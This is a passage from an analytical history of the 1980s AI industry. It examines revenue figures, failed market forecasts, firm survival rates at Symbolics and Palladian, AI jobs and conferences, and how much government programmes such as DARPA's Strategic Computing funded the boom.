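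### Phillips's chart and the $400 million

Phillips gives two revenue totals for the industry that seem to conflict. A chart of revenue from 1983 to 1990 has an axis that runs to $1.2 billion, which suggests that the tallest bar is around $1 billion. But when Phillips compares forecasts for 1990 with actual revenue, the actual figure is about $400 million, taken from a Wall Street Journal article of 5 July 1990.

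The chart averages figures from several publications, and Phillips warns that it is only a rough gauge. Two of its three listed sources are magazine articles from January and July 1985. Any figures they gave for later years must have been forecasts, so the chart may mix actual results with 1985 forecasts, which were high.

Hardware could explain much of the remaining gap. The Spang Robinson figure for 1987 is $389 million without hardware, almost the same as the Journal's $400 million. With hardware it is $640 million, and the newsletter forecast that this total would double by 1989. Most likely, the $400 million covers software and services around 1990, while the chart adds hardware and some optimistic forecasts. But Phillips wrote that actual revenue "averaged" around $400 million, which could also mean an average of several estimates for one year or of several years.

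The fall from the highest bar in the chart to the $400 million is about 60 per cent, but much of it could be because the two numbers cover different things. A forecaster should therefore not treat them as the peak and the trough.

### What investors put in

Phillips lists the money raised by individual firms but gives no total for the industry. By 1986 the four best-known expert system companies had raised $72 million: $29 million at IntelliCorp, $17 million at Teknowledge, $15 million at Inference and $11 million at Carnegie Group. Symbolics raised more than $70 million, Lisp Machines Inc. $40 million, and Palladian, which sold software that advised managers on investments, more than $20 million. The seven companies raised at least $200 million in total over most of the decade.

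Not all of this was venture capital. IntelliCorp had sold shares to the public, and large companies such as Ford, General Motors and Digital Equipment bought stakes in firms whose products they wanted to use. Even if the total for all AI start-ups was several times this amount, it would still be far below $1 billion a year.

About $130 million of the $200 million went to Symbolics, Lisp Machines Inc. and Palladian. All three had closed or filed for bankruptcy by January 1993. Investors didn't necessarily lose all of it, because anyone who sold Symbolics shares soon after it went public could have made a good profit.

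AI companies were losing money while the industry's sales were near their highest, so a forecaster who looked only at revenue in 1987 would have seen a boom. An IEEE news article that Horton (1988) reposted to an online discussion group reported that Symbolics lost more than $25 million on sales of $104 million in its 1987 financial year. *Expert systems*, by Ovum's Johnson, Hewett and colleagues (1988), reported that all four leading American software firms had run into losses in 1987 and 1988, as had most of the British pioneers.

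Some money was still available afterwards. AICorp, which sold expert system tools for mainframe computers, raised $21.4 million from a share sale in June 1990. But Phillips found that most financiers avoided firms labelled "artificial intelligence" in the early 1990s. Venture funding for AI may well have halved, but we would need yearly totals to confirm it. Ovum's chart of investment in the industry shows a first wave, a decline and the beginning of a second wave, but its vertical axis has no numbers.

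### How the forecasts did

The best-known market forecasts were far too high. According to Phillips, 1986 projections for the AI market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion, in the magazine Financial World, to $12 billion, from the consulting firm Arthur D. Little. The Wall Street Journal put the market at $400 million, so the projections were 5 to 30 times too high.

| Forecaster | Made in | Market | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast divided by outcome |
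|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur D. Little | 1986 | AI, 1990 | $12bn | About $400m | 30 |
| Financial World | 1986 | AI, 1990 | $2bn | About $400m | 5 |
| INPUT | 1985 | AI software and services, 1990 | $885m | About $400m | 2.2 |
| Cutter Information Corp. | 1989 | Mainframe expert system tools, US, 1989 | $25m | $22m | 1.1 |

The first two ratios would be smaller if the forecasts included hardware and the $400 million did not. If hardware sales in 1990 were the same as in 1987, about $250 million, the total would be $650 million, and the forecasts would be about 3 and 18 times too high. Even if revenue had reached the top of Phillips's chart, $1.2 billion, Arthur D. Little's forecast would have been ten times too high.

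To grow from the $250 million that Wetlaufer reported to $2 billion in 1990, the market would have had to expand by about 52 per cent a year for five years. INPUT assumed almost the same rate, 50 per cent, but started from a smaller market. Reaching Arthur D. Little's $12 billion from $250 million would have required growth of about 117 per cent a year.

INPUT's forecast would have looked sound, even cautious, for the first two years. Steady growth from its 1986 estimate to its 1990 forecast implies about $290 million in 1987, well below the Spang Robinson figure of $389 million for that year. By 1990 growth had nearly stopped, so the forecast was more than twice the outcome. Early agreement with the forecast was weak evidence that the boom would last, because the forecast and the sales reflected the same few years of rapid growth.

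Arthur D. Little also stood to gain from a large market. Its Artificial Intelligence Applications Center was developing systems for NASA and for stockbrokers, and by the end of the decade Harmon listed the firm among the largest consultancies working on expert systems. Wetlaufer reported that Arthur D. Little had made a still longer-range forecast, of a $126 billion American market by 2005. Two years later Thomas Martin, who directed the firm's AI programme, told the IEEE reporter that AI was "clearly not the broadly based technology people thought it was" a few years before.

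The setbacks of 1987 didn't end the optimism. In August 1988, more than a year after the bankruptcy of Lisp Machines Inc., the Spang Robinson Report expected AI revenue to double from $640 million in 1987 to $1.29 billion in 1989. It foresaw that Lisp machine sales would stagnate, slipping from $170 million to $161 million, but expected other computers and software to more than make up for it. Ovum had expected expert systems to grow by more than 30 per cent a year well into the 1990s. Harmon estimated that US sales of tools and related consulting grew by 19 per cent in 1989.

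In January 1990 Harmon announced that "the AI winter is over" and predicted that 1991 and 1992 would be even better than 1990. Six months later, The Wall Street Journal reported in a headline that the bright outlook for AI had given way to "Slow Growth and Big Cutbacks".

Harmon's revenue forecasts for the next year were much better. He expected mainframe tools to earn $25 million in 1989, and they earned about $22 million. Tools written in Lisp earned $22.5 million against a forecast of $23 million. His forecasts of copies sold were less accurate. He expected vendors to sell 400 copies of mainframe tools and 7,000 of mid-priced ones, but they sold about 237 and 4,500. Buyers had started with a few copies and put off buying the rest.

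### How far spending fell

The table supports three estimates of how much the industry's revenue changed between its peak and 1990, depending on what the $400 million includes.

| Starting figure | Assumption about the $400m for 1990 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| $389m in 1987, without hardware | Also without hardware | Up 3% |
| $640m in 1987, with hardware | Also with hardware | Down 38% |
| About $1bn, from the top of Phillips's chart | Same scope as the chart | Down 60% |

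The first estimate fits the other evidence best. The Journal's headline mentioned slow growth, and Harmon found that tool sales were still rising. Consumer prices rose by about 15 per cent between 1987 and 1990, so a 3 per cent rise was a fall of about 11 per cent after inflation. On this reading, the industry stagnated. That was a disaster for companies that had hired staff and rented offices in expectation of 50 per cent growth, but it was far from an investment collapse. Only the third estimate meets that definition, and it relies on a chart that probably includes forecasts.

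Combining figures from two newsletters can also make sales appear to collapse when they did not. The Spang Robinson Report put sales of expert system tools at $139 million in 1987, and Cutter's table puts them at $67.5 million in 1988, excluding consulting. That would be a one-year fall of 51 per cent, just enough to count as a collapse. But Ovum's figures were about twice Cutter's, and doubling $67.5 million gives $135 million. Nearly all of the apparent fall could be due to the newsletters estimating sales differently.

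Lisp machines are a stronger case. Phillips gives sales of $200 million for 1986, of which Symbolics had 58 per cent, Lisp Machines Inc. 13 per cent, Texas Instruments 12 per cent, Xerox 9 per cent and smaller makers 8 per cent. Spang Robinson gives $170 million for 1987, only 15 per cent less. Later sales can only be estimated roughly from which makers remained.

Lisp Machines Inc. and Texas Instruments were both out of the business by 1991, and Xerox had closed its AI sales company in 1989. These three accounted for about $68 million of the 1986 market. Symbolics accounted for about $116 million, but its revenue in the last quarter of 1987 was $23 million, or $92 million a year. If Symbolics had stayed at that level and the smaller makers had kept their $16 million, the market in 1991 would have been about $108 million, 46 per cent below its peak. A slightly larger drop in Symbolics's revenue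 would have taken the fall past half, and the company was heading for bankruptcy.

The estimate is uncertain because Symbolics also earned money from software and services, and because the $200 million for 1986 may be too high, since its source published it before the year was over. If the true peak was the $170 million of 1987, Symbolics and the smaller makers together would have had to lose about another fifth of their sales to meet the 50 per cent threshold. That is still likely, and Lisp machines almost certainly meet the threshold by the early 1990s.

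But many AI groups kept buying computers, switching to cheaper, more general ones. The Spang Robinson Report forecast that sales of general workstations for AI would rise from $81 million in 1987 to $277 million in 1989, which would have more than replaced the lost Lisp machine sales. That forecast was probably too high, like most of the others. Even so, spending on AI hardware fell less than Lisp machine sales did.

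The industry may have shrunk further after 1990. Computerworld's *AI burnout* (1994) describes a shake-out by 1993 and the relief of the expert system companies that survived it. The encyclopedia article *AI winter* puts the low point for expert systems in 1993. To halve from their 1987 level, sales of software and services would have had to fall below about $195 million, losing half of what remained in 1990 within about three years. Neither account gives sales figures that could confirm or rule this out.

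Any later AI statistics would also leave out sales under new names, just as they would leave out renamed research grants. Johnson and colleagues noted in 1988 that some vendors were already avoiding the AI label because earlier overselling had put customers off, and Harmon predicted that the term "expert systems" would disappear by the end of 1990.

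## What happened to the companies and the jobs

Companies can fail even when their market only stops growing. Phillips followed 13 American AI firms until May 1999. By then three had gone bankrupt or closed, three had become part of larger companies, and seven were still independent, though few of those seven still sold their 1980s products.

### Thirteen firms

Most of the figures in the table come from Phillips. Symbolics's revenue comes from *Symbolics, Inc*, a 1998 MIT course paper by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, and most of the information on what later happened to the companies comes from Senator. Lisp Machines Inc. appears as LMI, and its revenue is estimated from its 13 per cent share of the 1986 market. A dash marks a missing figure or a firm that Phillips does not follow past 1999.

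| Firm | Main product in the 1980s | Money raised | Highest reported revenue | State in 1999 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics | Lisp machines | Over $70m | $114m (fiscal 1986) | Bankrupt in 1993; a successor supported its software | – |
| LMI | Lisp machines | $40m | About $26m (1986) | Bankrupt in 1987 | Gone |
| IntelliCorp | Shells | $29m by 1986 | $22m (1989) | Independent; business software | Sold its assets in 2019 |
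| Teknowledge | Shells, consulting | $17m by 1986 | $14m (1988) | Independent; knowledge-processing software | Closed between 2007 and 2010 |
| Inference | Shells, consulting | About $30m | – | Independent; customer service software | Bought in 1999 |
| Carnegie Group | Custom expert systems | $11m by 1986, $11m in 1995 | – | Owned by Logica | – |
| AICorp | English-language database queries, shells | About $30m | $4.5m (1985) | Part of Platinum Technology | – |
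| Neuron Data | Shells for small computers | – | – | Independent; customer relations software | – |
| Gold Hill | Lisp for personal computers | – | – | Independent; Lisp and expert system tools | – |
| Lucid | Lisp for workstations | $15m | $5m | Broken up; Harlequin sold its Lisp | – |
| Apex | Financial planning systems | – | $8m to $9m | Independent; network management software | – |
| Palladian | Financial and factory planning systems | Over $20m | About $3m | Closed in 1989 | Gone |
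| Cycorp | A database of common-sense knowledge | – | – | Independent | Still operating in 2024 |

Phillips classified 23 per cent of the firms as bankrupt, 23 per cent as part of larger companies and 54 per cent as independent, and concluded that most had survived in some form. Senator writes that none of the four best-known expert system companies (Teknowledge, Inference, Carnegie Group and IntelliCorp) exists today. Both statements are correct because they use different definitions and dates. Phillips counted a firm as a survivor if its products survived inside another company, and looked 12 years after the first Lisp machine bankruptcy. Senator counted only the original companies, 39 years after that bankruptcy.

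A constant rate of loss is enough to explain both findings. Excluding Cycorp, which dates from 1995, six of the other 12 firms lost their independence between 1987 and 1999. That corresponds to a hazard rate of about 5.6 per cent, which is the chance that a firm still independent at the start of a year loses its independence during that year. At the same rate, about one firm in ten would still be independent in 2026, and the chance that all four leading firms had lost their independence would be about 64 per cent. The loss of all four is therefore little evidence that the industry was unusually unlucky after 1999.

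Eleven of the 13 firms failed, were bought or changed business, which also meets the definition of an industry collapse. Phillips lists Lucid among the firms that survived inside a larger company, but its creditors got about 20 cents on the dollar, so it counts as a failure, as do Symbolics, LMI and Palladian. Larger companies bought Carnegie Group and AICorp. Five more firms had moved into other lines, such as customer service software, and only Gold Hill and Cycorp remained in much the same business. All but LMI and Palladian survived in some form, which is also 11 of the 13, so a forecaster could accurately report either "85 per cent collapsed" or "85 per cent survived". Three of the five firms that changed business still used expert system technology, and counting them as unchanged would still leave 62 per cent of the firms collapsed.

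Counting firms also gives Palladian, with $3 million in revenue, the same weight as Symbolics, with $114 million. The eight firms with revenue figures took in about $197 million in their best reported years, and the four failures among them account for $148 million of that, or three-quarters. If the other five firms averaged $20 million each, which is generous, the four failures would still account for about half. The roughly one-third of firms that failed had therefore earned at least half of the revenue.

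The sample probably understates the failures. Phillips worked from press coverage and more than 20 interviews, and small firms that closed early left few articles and few people to interview. Peter Hart, co-founder of the expert system company Syntelligence, recalled in *Communications of the ACM* that new firms seemed to form at the rate of one a week. *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits* counts 110 exhibitors at the 1986 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), some of them large computer makers. Several firms that Phillips mentions only in passing did badly. Intelligent Technology Group, which Carnegie Group's first president left to found, filed for bankruptcy in 1991, and Xerox closed Envos, the company it set up to sell its Lisp machines, after about a year.

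### Symbolics

Symbolics began in April 1980 with 21 founders, most of them from MIT's AI laboratory. According to Graylin and colleagues, most employees at first stayed in the laboratory and used its machines while Symbolics paid their salaries, and in return the laboratory used the company's software for free. The company nearly ran out of cash in 1982 because its new model was months late and investors wanted to see it working before they would invest. Symbolics sent a teenage programmer to its Los Angeles plant, and he got three machines running.

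Symbolics then grew very quickly, from 300 employees at the start of 1984 to 800 in 1986. That year it told reporters that more than 450 customer sites were using over 2,000 of its machines. Its revenue for the first nine months of that fiscal year was up 72 per cent. It lent a computer to an IndyCar racing team in exchange for sponsorship recognition. Graylin and colleagues describe lavish offices, company cars, pay above the industry norm and few controls on spending. In 1986 the company signed ten-year leases on offices near Boston and in Los Angeles, expecting to need the space.

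| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6m | $12.6m | $114.2m |
| 1987 | $82.1m | $21.6m | $103.7m |
| 1988 | $55.6m | $25.5m | $81.1m |

The losses came before revenue had fallen far. Tech Monitor reported that Symbolics lost $18.1 million in its first quarter, after charges, and expected to lose just under $5 million in its second, on sales of about $23 million. It had made a profit of $3.1 million in the second quarter a year earlier. The company laid off 160 people, 17 per cent of its workforce, including its heads of engineering and sales. Tech Monitor blamed software firms such as Carnegie Group, which were rewriting their tools to run on ordinary computers. These figures match fiscal 1987, so nearly all of that year's loss of more than $25 million, reported in the article that Horton reposted, came in the first half. Sales for the whole year were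 only 9 per cent lower than the year before.

Product sales fell by 45 per cent in two years, while income from training and consulting doubled. These figures are further evidence that Lisp machine sales more than halved. Using Symbolics's 1988 product sales lowers the earlier estimate of the 1991 market to about $72 million, 64 per cent below the 1986 peak.

The managers disagreed about how to respond. Brian Sear, whom the board had hired in December 1986 to run operations, cut staff and wanted to sell hardware and software separately to a broad market, as Sun did. Russell Noftsker, the co-founder who ran the company, wanted to build better high-end machines. Both were gone by early 1988. The next chief executive, Jay Wurts, reduced the workforce to 450, and the company became profitable again for a time. But it had trouble subletting its offices and was still losing money on the leases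 when it filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

Symbolics's revenue in fiscal 1988, its second bad year, was higher than its $69 million in fiscal 1985, when it was a celebrated success. The company got into trouble largely because it had hired staff and rented space for a much bigger market.

### Palladian

Palladian was much smaller and failed faster. Its founder, Phil Cooper, had sold an earlier software company and then enrolled at MIT's business school to study how companies could use AI. He used his master's thesis as the business plan for Palladian in 1984. Its investors included the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, Morgan Stanley and Harvard University.

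Cooper had seen that customers struggled with empty shells, so Palladian sold finished expert systems. The first, the Financial Advisor, came out in August 1985 at $95,000 a copy. It contained the expertise of professors from the business school and helped finance directors judge large investments. The name put off other managers, so Palladian renamed it the Management Advisor in December 1986. Annual revenue peaked at an estimated $3 million, equal to about 32 copies at the list price.

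In 1987 Palladian rented a billboard near its Cambridge offices that listed the Garden of Eden, Plymouth Rock, Kitty Hawk and "AI Alley" as great beginnings. That year it released a second product, the Operations Advisor, for planning factory work, at $136,000 a copy. Within months it sold the whole product to Carnegie Group for $30,000. Carnegie Group moved the program to personal computers and by 1990 was charging $4,000 for it.

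Cooper resigned in August 1987. By then annual revenue had fallen to between $1 million and $2 million, and the company had lost its three best programmers. His successor laid off the remaining staff, and Palladian closed in May 1989, even though it had avoided the shell business. Cooper later told Phillips that the company had been too tied to Lisp. It had moved its main product from Symbolics machines to a cheaper workstation in March 1987, but that was too late. Phillips suspects Palladian also failed because its rules came from academics rather than people in industry.

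### How the other software firms lasted

The software firms that survived did so mostly by selling consulting and custom work. Custom work brought in 90 per cent of Carnegie Group's revenue in 1986, and all of Inference's profit from 1988 to 1990 came from consulting. Inference's consultants also started a side project to build software for customer service staff, which did well enough for the company to go public in 1995.

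Consulting firms depended on a few large clients, and some of their crises had little to do with AI. Apex built its financial planning system with money from the insurer Travelers. When changes to US tax law eliminated the tax shelters that the system helped to sell, Travelers left, and Apex's annual revenue fell from $8 million or $9 million to $2 million "in a day". In 1992 Carnegie Group lost its defence business, which brought in 40 per cent of its revenue, and in 1996 it lost a telephone company that brought in another 30 per cent. It still had 300 employees when Logica, a British firm, bought it for $35 million in 1998. Although the sale was not a disaster for the staff, it counts towards an industry collapse under the definition.

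The companies also ran into trouble at different times. Teknowledge lost $10 million on revenue of $14 million in 1988. IntelliCorp made a profit of almost $1 million on revenue of $22 million the following year. Its troubles began only when it moved away from its main shell, which confused customers, who stopped buying. It agreed to sell itself for $34 million in August 1991, but the deal fell through after the buyer ran into losses. A base rate for the 1980s that used data only through 1989 would have counted IntelliCorp as a success.

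### Was the attrition normal?

Founders of several of these firms met with historians in California in May 2018 and argued about what had gone wrong. In the transcript, the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), IntelliCorp co-founder Peter Friedland said that much of the attrition was normal for venture-backed companies. He said their investors need to get their money back through a share sale or a takeover, so even successful companies rarely keep the same name for more than ten years. He added that only one of the four leading biotechnology firms of the same period had survived.

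Burton Grad, a software industry veteran who was moderating, said he disagreed "violently". "The industry grew," he said of other software markets. "Yours didn't." Individual companies had vanished from those markets too, he said, but the markets had become huge. Adobe was the only survivor in desktop publishing, and relational databases had produced companies worth tens of billions of dollars.

Phillips, recounting Lucid's history, reports a rule of thumb that venture capitalists expect about 30 per cent of their companies to fail, 50 per cent to become the "walking dead", which survive without growing much, and 20 per cent to succeed. By this rough measure, 13 companies should produce about four failures and two or three successes. Four did fail, as Friedland's argument would predict, but none became a large and lasting company. If each had had an independent 20 per cent chance of success,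 the chance that none would succeed would have been only about 5 per cent. The firms were not independent, since they shared customers and often a platform, and an investor who sold at the right time may have profited from a company that later shrank. Even so, ordinary attrition explains the four failures much better than it explains the lack of large, lasting successes.

People at the meeting explained the companies' decline in different ways. Edward Feigenbaum thought AI had been too obscure in the early 1980s to attract first-rate executives, and Friedland believed that a chief executive as good as Oracle's Larry Ellison would have kept any of the companies alive. Harmon, the newsletter editor, replied that sales had faded at about the same time at firms that sold to owners of personal computers and mainframes, and those firms had no academic founders to blame. Harmon thought demand was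 too small. Douglas Lenat, who founded Cycorp, blamed the tools, which were so complicated that customers switched off most features.

Brad Allen of Inference gave the account most relevant to forecasting. Inference was taking in $1 million a month soon after it shipped its first product, but Allen said this demand was "an illusion because it was all early adopters". After trying the tools, those buyers decided that expert systems were too expensive or that they could build their own. Allen and the other speakers were recalling events from 30 years earlier and had reputations to protect, but his account is consistent with Harmon's sales figures from the time.

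### Jobs

The evidence on jobs comes from headcounts at particular firms, conference records and recollections. Specialists were scarce during the boom. Communications of the ACM describes a "frenzied" market in 1984, in which anyone with a few months of AI experience could find well-paid work. Senator recalls articles from 1985 and 1986 that assumed AI scientists could choose among many sponsors, and thinks this attitude probably put off future sponsors. In 1988 the newsletter editor Harvey Newquist, quoted by Graylin and colleagues, wondered whether the world's 7,000 or so Lisp machines outnumbered its experienced Lisp programmers. The US Commerce Department estimated that the country had 2,000 to 3,000 Lisp programmers, which suggests that the machines did outnumber them.

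The firms most dependent on Lisp lost most of their staff. Symbolics employed about 940 people before the layoffs that Tech Monitor reported, LMI had 170 in 1985, and Gold Hill had 85 at its height. After the cuts at Symbolics, LMI's bankruptcy and Gold Hill's layoffs of March 1990, their combined staff was about 460, roughly 60 per cent lower. But the team behind LMI's industrial control software left in 1986 to set up Gensym, which by 1999 employed more than 250 people, more than LMI had in 1985.

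Harmon advised judging a market by counting the people and vendors at its main conference. About 5,100 people attended AAAI's 1986 meeting, and about the same number attended the international AI conference in 1987. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply to a low around 1999, and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. By this measure, the field kept shrinking for about six years after 1993, the usual date for the end of the AI winter.

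In 1989 AAAI started a separate conference for AI systems already in use, and Senator's counts of its papers cover the middle of the slump. It had 30 papers in 1989, 22 in 1990, 21 in 1991, 19 in 1992, 16 in both 1993 and 1994, 17 in 1995 and 18 in 1996. The 47 per cent fall from 1989 to 1993 may not reflect a collapse in practical AI work, because organisers decide how many papers to accept, and companies had less reason to advertise a system as AI once the label had lost its appeal.

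Usama Fayyad, who finished a doctorate in AI in 1991, later said that no company would hire anyone from the field. This is one person's memory, reported second-hand in A History of AI's *Someone Said This Would Happen*. Employers did hire people with the same skills for work under other names. *Between the Booms* reports that some corporate AI groups dropped the label and carried on, and that companies kept automating decisions with rules but called the result "business logic".

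Universities changed more slowly. Thomas Haigh, the historian who wrote both essays, found no sign that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left in large numbers. In 1991 the main American model curriculum for computer science included AI and robotics among the ten subjects every student should study. But research grants became harder to get, which left fewer places for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. So the slump was hardest on people at the start of their careers and on staff at start-ups. A count of job titles containing "AI" would exaggerate the slump.

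### Companies and hiring today

Conference figures are a weaker gauge now than in Harmon's day because AI researchers are spread across about a dozen large conferences instead of two, but they still show how quickly attention has moved. Senator found one paper with large language models in its title at AAAI's 2022 conference, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. In the early 1980s, no more than nine papers a year at the same conference had "expert" in their titles, though the conference was far smaller. Researchers have also moved from universities to companies again, this time partly because universities cannot afford the computers that the largest models need.

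The AI industry is structured differently today. In fiscal 1987 Symbolics, the best-known specialist, earned about 16 per cent of the industry's revenue, and dozens of small firms shared much of the rest. Now Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft account for most of the spending on infrastructure, and AI is only part of their business. OpenAI and Anthropic are more like Symbolics because AI is their whole business. Symbolics lost about 24 cents per dollar of sales in its worst year, while OpenAI lost about $1.35 per dollar in 2024, which was possible only because investors were willing to cover the loss.

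A forecaster who counts only bankruptcies will miss companies that abandon a technology but survive. Texas Instruments and Xerox both gave up Lisp machines and carried on with their other businesses. Google or Microsoft could do the same on a far larger scale. If either halved its AI spending, the effect on the industry could be greater than the failure of a hundred start-ups, but the survival rate for AI companies would not change.

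## Who paid for AI then and who pays now

Government money was a smaller part of the 1980s AI business than Thomas Haigh implies in Communications of the ACM when he calls the boom a "government-funded AI bubble", and it kept rising after the crash began. Trial purchases mattered more than government money. Today's AI companies have many more paying customers, which may be a reason to discount the comparison with the 1980s, but they have also spent much further ahead of their income.

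### The national programmes

Four large programmes of the 1980s paid for computing research that included AI.

| Programme | Years | Budget | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing, US | 1983–93 | $1bn | The Defense Department |
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982–92 | ¥54bn | The Japanese government |
| Alvey, Britain | 1983–88 | £350m | Government about £200m, industry the rest |
| MCC, US | From 1983 | Perhaps $500m | Probably member companies, for the most part |

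The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that DARPA committed $1 billion to its Strategic Computing program over a planned ten years. DARPA had spent almost exactly that by 1993, according to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). The money went to chips, parallel computers (which work on many parts of a problem at once) and AI software. DARPA meant to combine them in three military projects: a self-driving land vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help the navy manage battles.

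Japan's Fifth Generation project cost ¥54.15 billion and employed about 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). The IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's main computing society, gives almost the same sum. Ishikawa converts the cost to about $417 million, which implies ¥130 to the dollar. At the 1985 rate of about ¥240, it was about $225 million. At either rate, the project alarmed American politicians but cost less than half as much as the American response.

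The British government planned to share the cost of the Alvey research programme with industry. In April 1983 it allotted £50 million of the research to universities and £300 million to industry, and put its own cost at around £200 million, according to Hansard (1983), the record of debates in Parliament. That would cover all the university work and half the industrial work. The government's contribution also depended on companies making theirs. By July 1985 it had allocated £133 million to 192 projects (Hansard, 1985). In a doctoral thesis, *Policy-making in information technology*, Keliher (1987) asks why a government that preached withdrawal from the market was putting money into one of Britain's fastest-growing industries. If the industry was already growing that fast, some of the research would probably have gone ahead without a subsidy.

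The figure for the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) is the least certain. Haigh writes that, starting in 1983, MCC gave Douglas Lenat 400 researchers and more than $500 million for Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge. But 400 researchers working until 1994, when Cyc moved to a private company, would have put in about 4,400 person-years, more than twice the 2,000 or so that Lenat had estimated for the whole project. The $500 million would also be half the cost of Strategic Computing. Both numbers fit MCC as a whole much better, since they work out to about $114,000 per researcher per year, a reasonable full cost for a research institute. Cyc probably received a small part of the total. Haigh describes MCC as government-sponsored, but much of its money was probably private because it was a consortium of companies.

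All four budgets also covered work other than AI. Hansard (1988) lists "intelligent knowledge-based systems", which included expert systems, as one of Alvey's four main subjects, alongside software engineering and chip design. An even split would have given it less than £90 million. Strategic Computing's AI programme had $19.8 million in 1986, about a sixth of that year's total, although the three military projects also used AI. Adding up the four headline budgets therefore greatly overstates how much governments paid for AI.

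### DARPA's spending, year by year

The National Research Council gives federal spending on AI research with and without Strategic Computing, so the difference is the programme's share. Roland and Shiman give separate figures from DARPA's budgets.

| Year | All federal AI research | DARPA's part | Strategic Computing (National Research Council) | Strategic Computing (Roland and Shiman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
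| 1984 | $106m | $78m | $49m | – |
| 1985 | $157m | $112m | $63m | $68m |
| 1986 | $252m | $179m | $116m | $116m |
| 1987 | $257m | $180m | $92m | $102m |
| 1988 | $274m | $187m | $115m | $132m |

The two estimates for Strategic Computing match in 1986 and differ by up to $17 million in other years. The match suggests that the federal statistics include the whole programme as AI research, even its chips and parallel computers, so the AI totals are probably too high.

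Federal spending on AI more than doubled between 1984 and 1986, then rose by about 9 per cent over the next two years, barely ahead of inflation. DARPA had planned to spend $150 million a year on Strategic Computing from 1986. Congress cut military research that winter, and then a new deficit law forced further cuts across the government. President Reagan exempted his missile defence programme, so other research absorbed its share of the cuts. Within about six months, DARPA's computing offices lost 31 per cent of their budget for the year. They protected AI better than other subjects, cutting it by only $1.7 million while the parallel computer programme fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million.

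Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in April 1987, and federal AI spending was higher in 1988 than in any earlier year. This weakens the claim that the boom ended because the government stopped paying. But federal spending had stopped growing a year before the bankruptcy, and a flat budget could hurt companies that had hired staff and rented space in expectation of growth. Symbolics signed its ten-year leases in 1986, the last year of rapid growth in federal spending.

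The cuts came after the mathematician and computer scientist Jack Schwartz took charge of DARPA's computing office in September 1987. He doubted that expert systems rested on general principles and thought their successes came from clever programming for particular cases. Richard Fikes, who ran IntelliCorp's DARPA project, recalled that Schwartz summoned contractors one at a time to a hotel dining hall and gave each 15 minutes to justify their funding. DARPA decided not to extend IntelliCorp's and Teknowledge's expert system work beyond their current contracts. It then moved its computing money towards fast machines for scientific calculation. Its budget for information sciences, which included basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

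Edward Feigenbaum, who had warned Americans about Japan, denied that AI funding fell because Americans stopped fearing Japan. He told the Computer History Museum meeting that DARPA had used Japan's Fifth Generation project as an excuse to continue a long-running AI programme. He recalled that in the 1960s a DARPA official had drawn funding for the agency's typical project as a line that fell to zero in five years, and its AI funding as a line that stayed level. If he was right, the surge in funding from 1984 to 1986 was unusual, and the later fall was partly a return to normal.

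### How much of the business was subsidy

In 1987 the federal government spent $257 million on AI research, and the AI industry sold about $640 million of software, services and hardware. That research spending equalled 40 per cent of the industry's sales, but researchers spent far less than that on its products, because research grants mostly pay salaries. About 60 per cent of the Strategic Computing programme's funds went to companies, according to the National Research Council. For 1987 that would be about $55 million, or 9 per cent of the AI industry's sales. Much of it went to companies outside the AI industry, since more than 20 of the programme's 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence firms.

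IntelliCorp, a leading start-up, won contracts worth about $1.3 million in 1984 and a further $2.8 million for 1985 to 1989. That is about $700,000 a year, or 3 per cent of the $22 million it earned in 1989. Teknowledge, another leading start-up, won $1.8 million for two years, and in 1986 its DARPA manager asked for $5.4 million for the next two. If DARPA paid all of that, it supplied up to a fifth of Teknowledge's revenue, which was $14 million in 1988. Losing a customer of that size hurts, but it does not explain a loss of $10 million in one year.

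Federal money had a larger indirect effect. The National Research Council credits Strategic Computing with attracting a great deal of industry investment and venture capital, and says the Lisp machine business was clearly tied to the programme. Federal money also helped companies survive long enough to find other customers. IntelliCorp was running out of cash when its shell went on sale in late 1983, and it received its first DARPA contract the following year.

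Federal money also led companies away from their other customers. General Motors, a major investor in Teknowledge, wanted its expert systems in C, a standard programming language. DARPA's second contract with Teknowledge did not allow funds for translating the company's new tool from Lisp into C. Teknowledge eventually made the tool work with C at its own expense, but could not sell it commercially. At the museum's meeting, Brad Allen of Inference complained more generally that federal spending had given the first expert system companies an "extremely skewed image" of the market.

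### Buyers who tried it once

A few buyers could produce a boom. Inference's sales started at $1 million a month, which Allen put down to early adopters. The most expensive expert system tools cost about $80,000, so $1 million a month meant 12 or 13 copies. Suppose 300 research groups in large companies and government were curious enough to buy one. Inference would have sold to all of them in two years. If one in five then bought another copy each year, yearly sales would fall from $12 million to $4.8 million, even though no customer had become less interested than expected. The 300 and the one in five are invented, but Allen described the same pattern.

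Feigenbaum said AI companies were selling to research and development groups and hit a "giant wall" when they tried to sell to anyone else. He had tried to get IntelliCorp's product from Shell's research group into the department that ran Shell's main computers. The manager there had already struggled to get approval for other new software and thought adding Lisp was crazy. Such managers had good reason for caution, because a failure in their systems could cost the company a fortune in a day and get them fired. A research group could buy or drop an expert system with little risk to the business.

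Some customers did get their money's worth. Denny Brown of Teknowledge recalled a system that looked for fraud and mismanagement in the accounts of car dealers who borrowed from General Motors' finance company. While the system was still being built, a dealer's bankruptcy cost the lender $8 million. The lender ran the unfinished software on the dealer's old accounts, and it detected the problem in records from about a year before the bankruptcy. Brown also cited an audit that found a system for Procter & Gamble had returned twice its cost in its first two years. Brian McCune of Advanced Decision Systems said that a military client credited his company's $1 million signal analysis system with saving $500 million. These are sellers' stories, told three decades later, but Haigh, who was also at the meeting, was surprised to find that most of the companies had had real customers.

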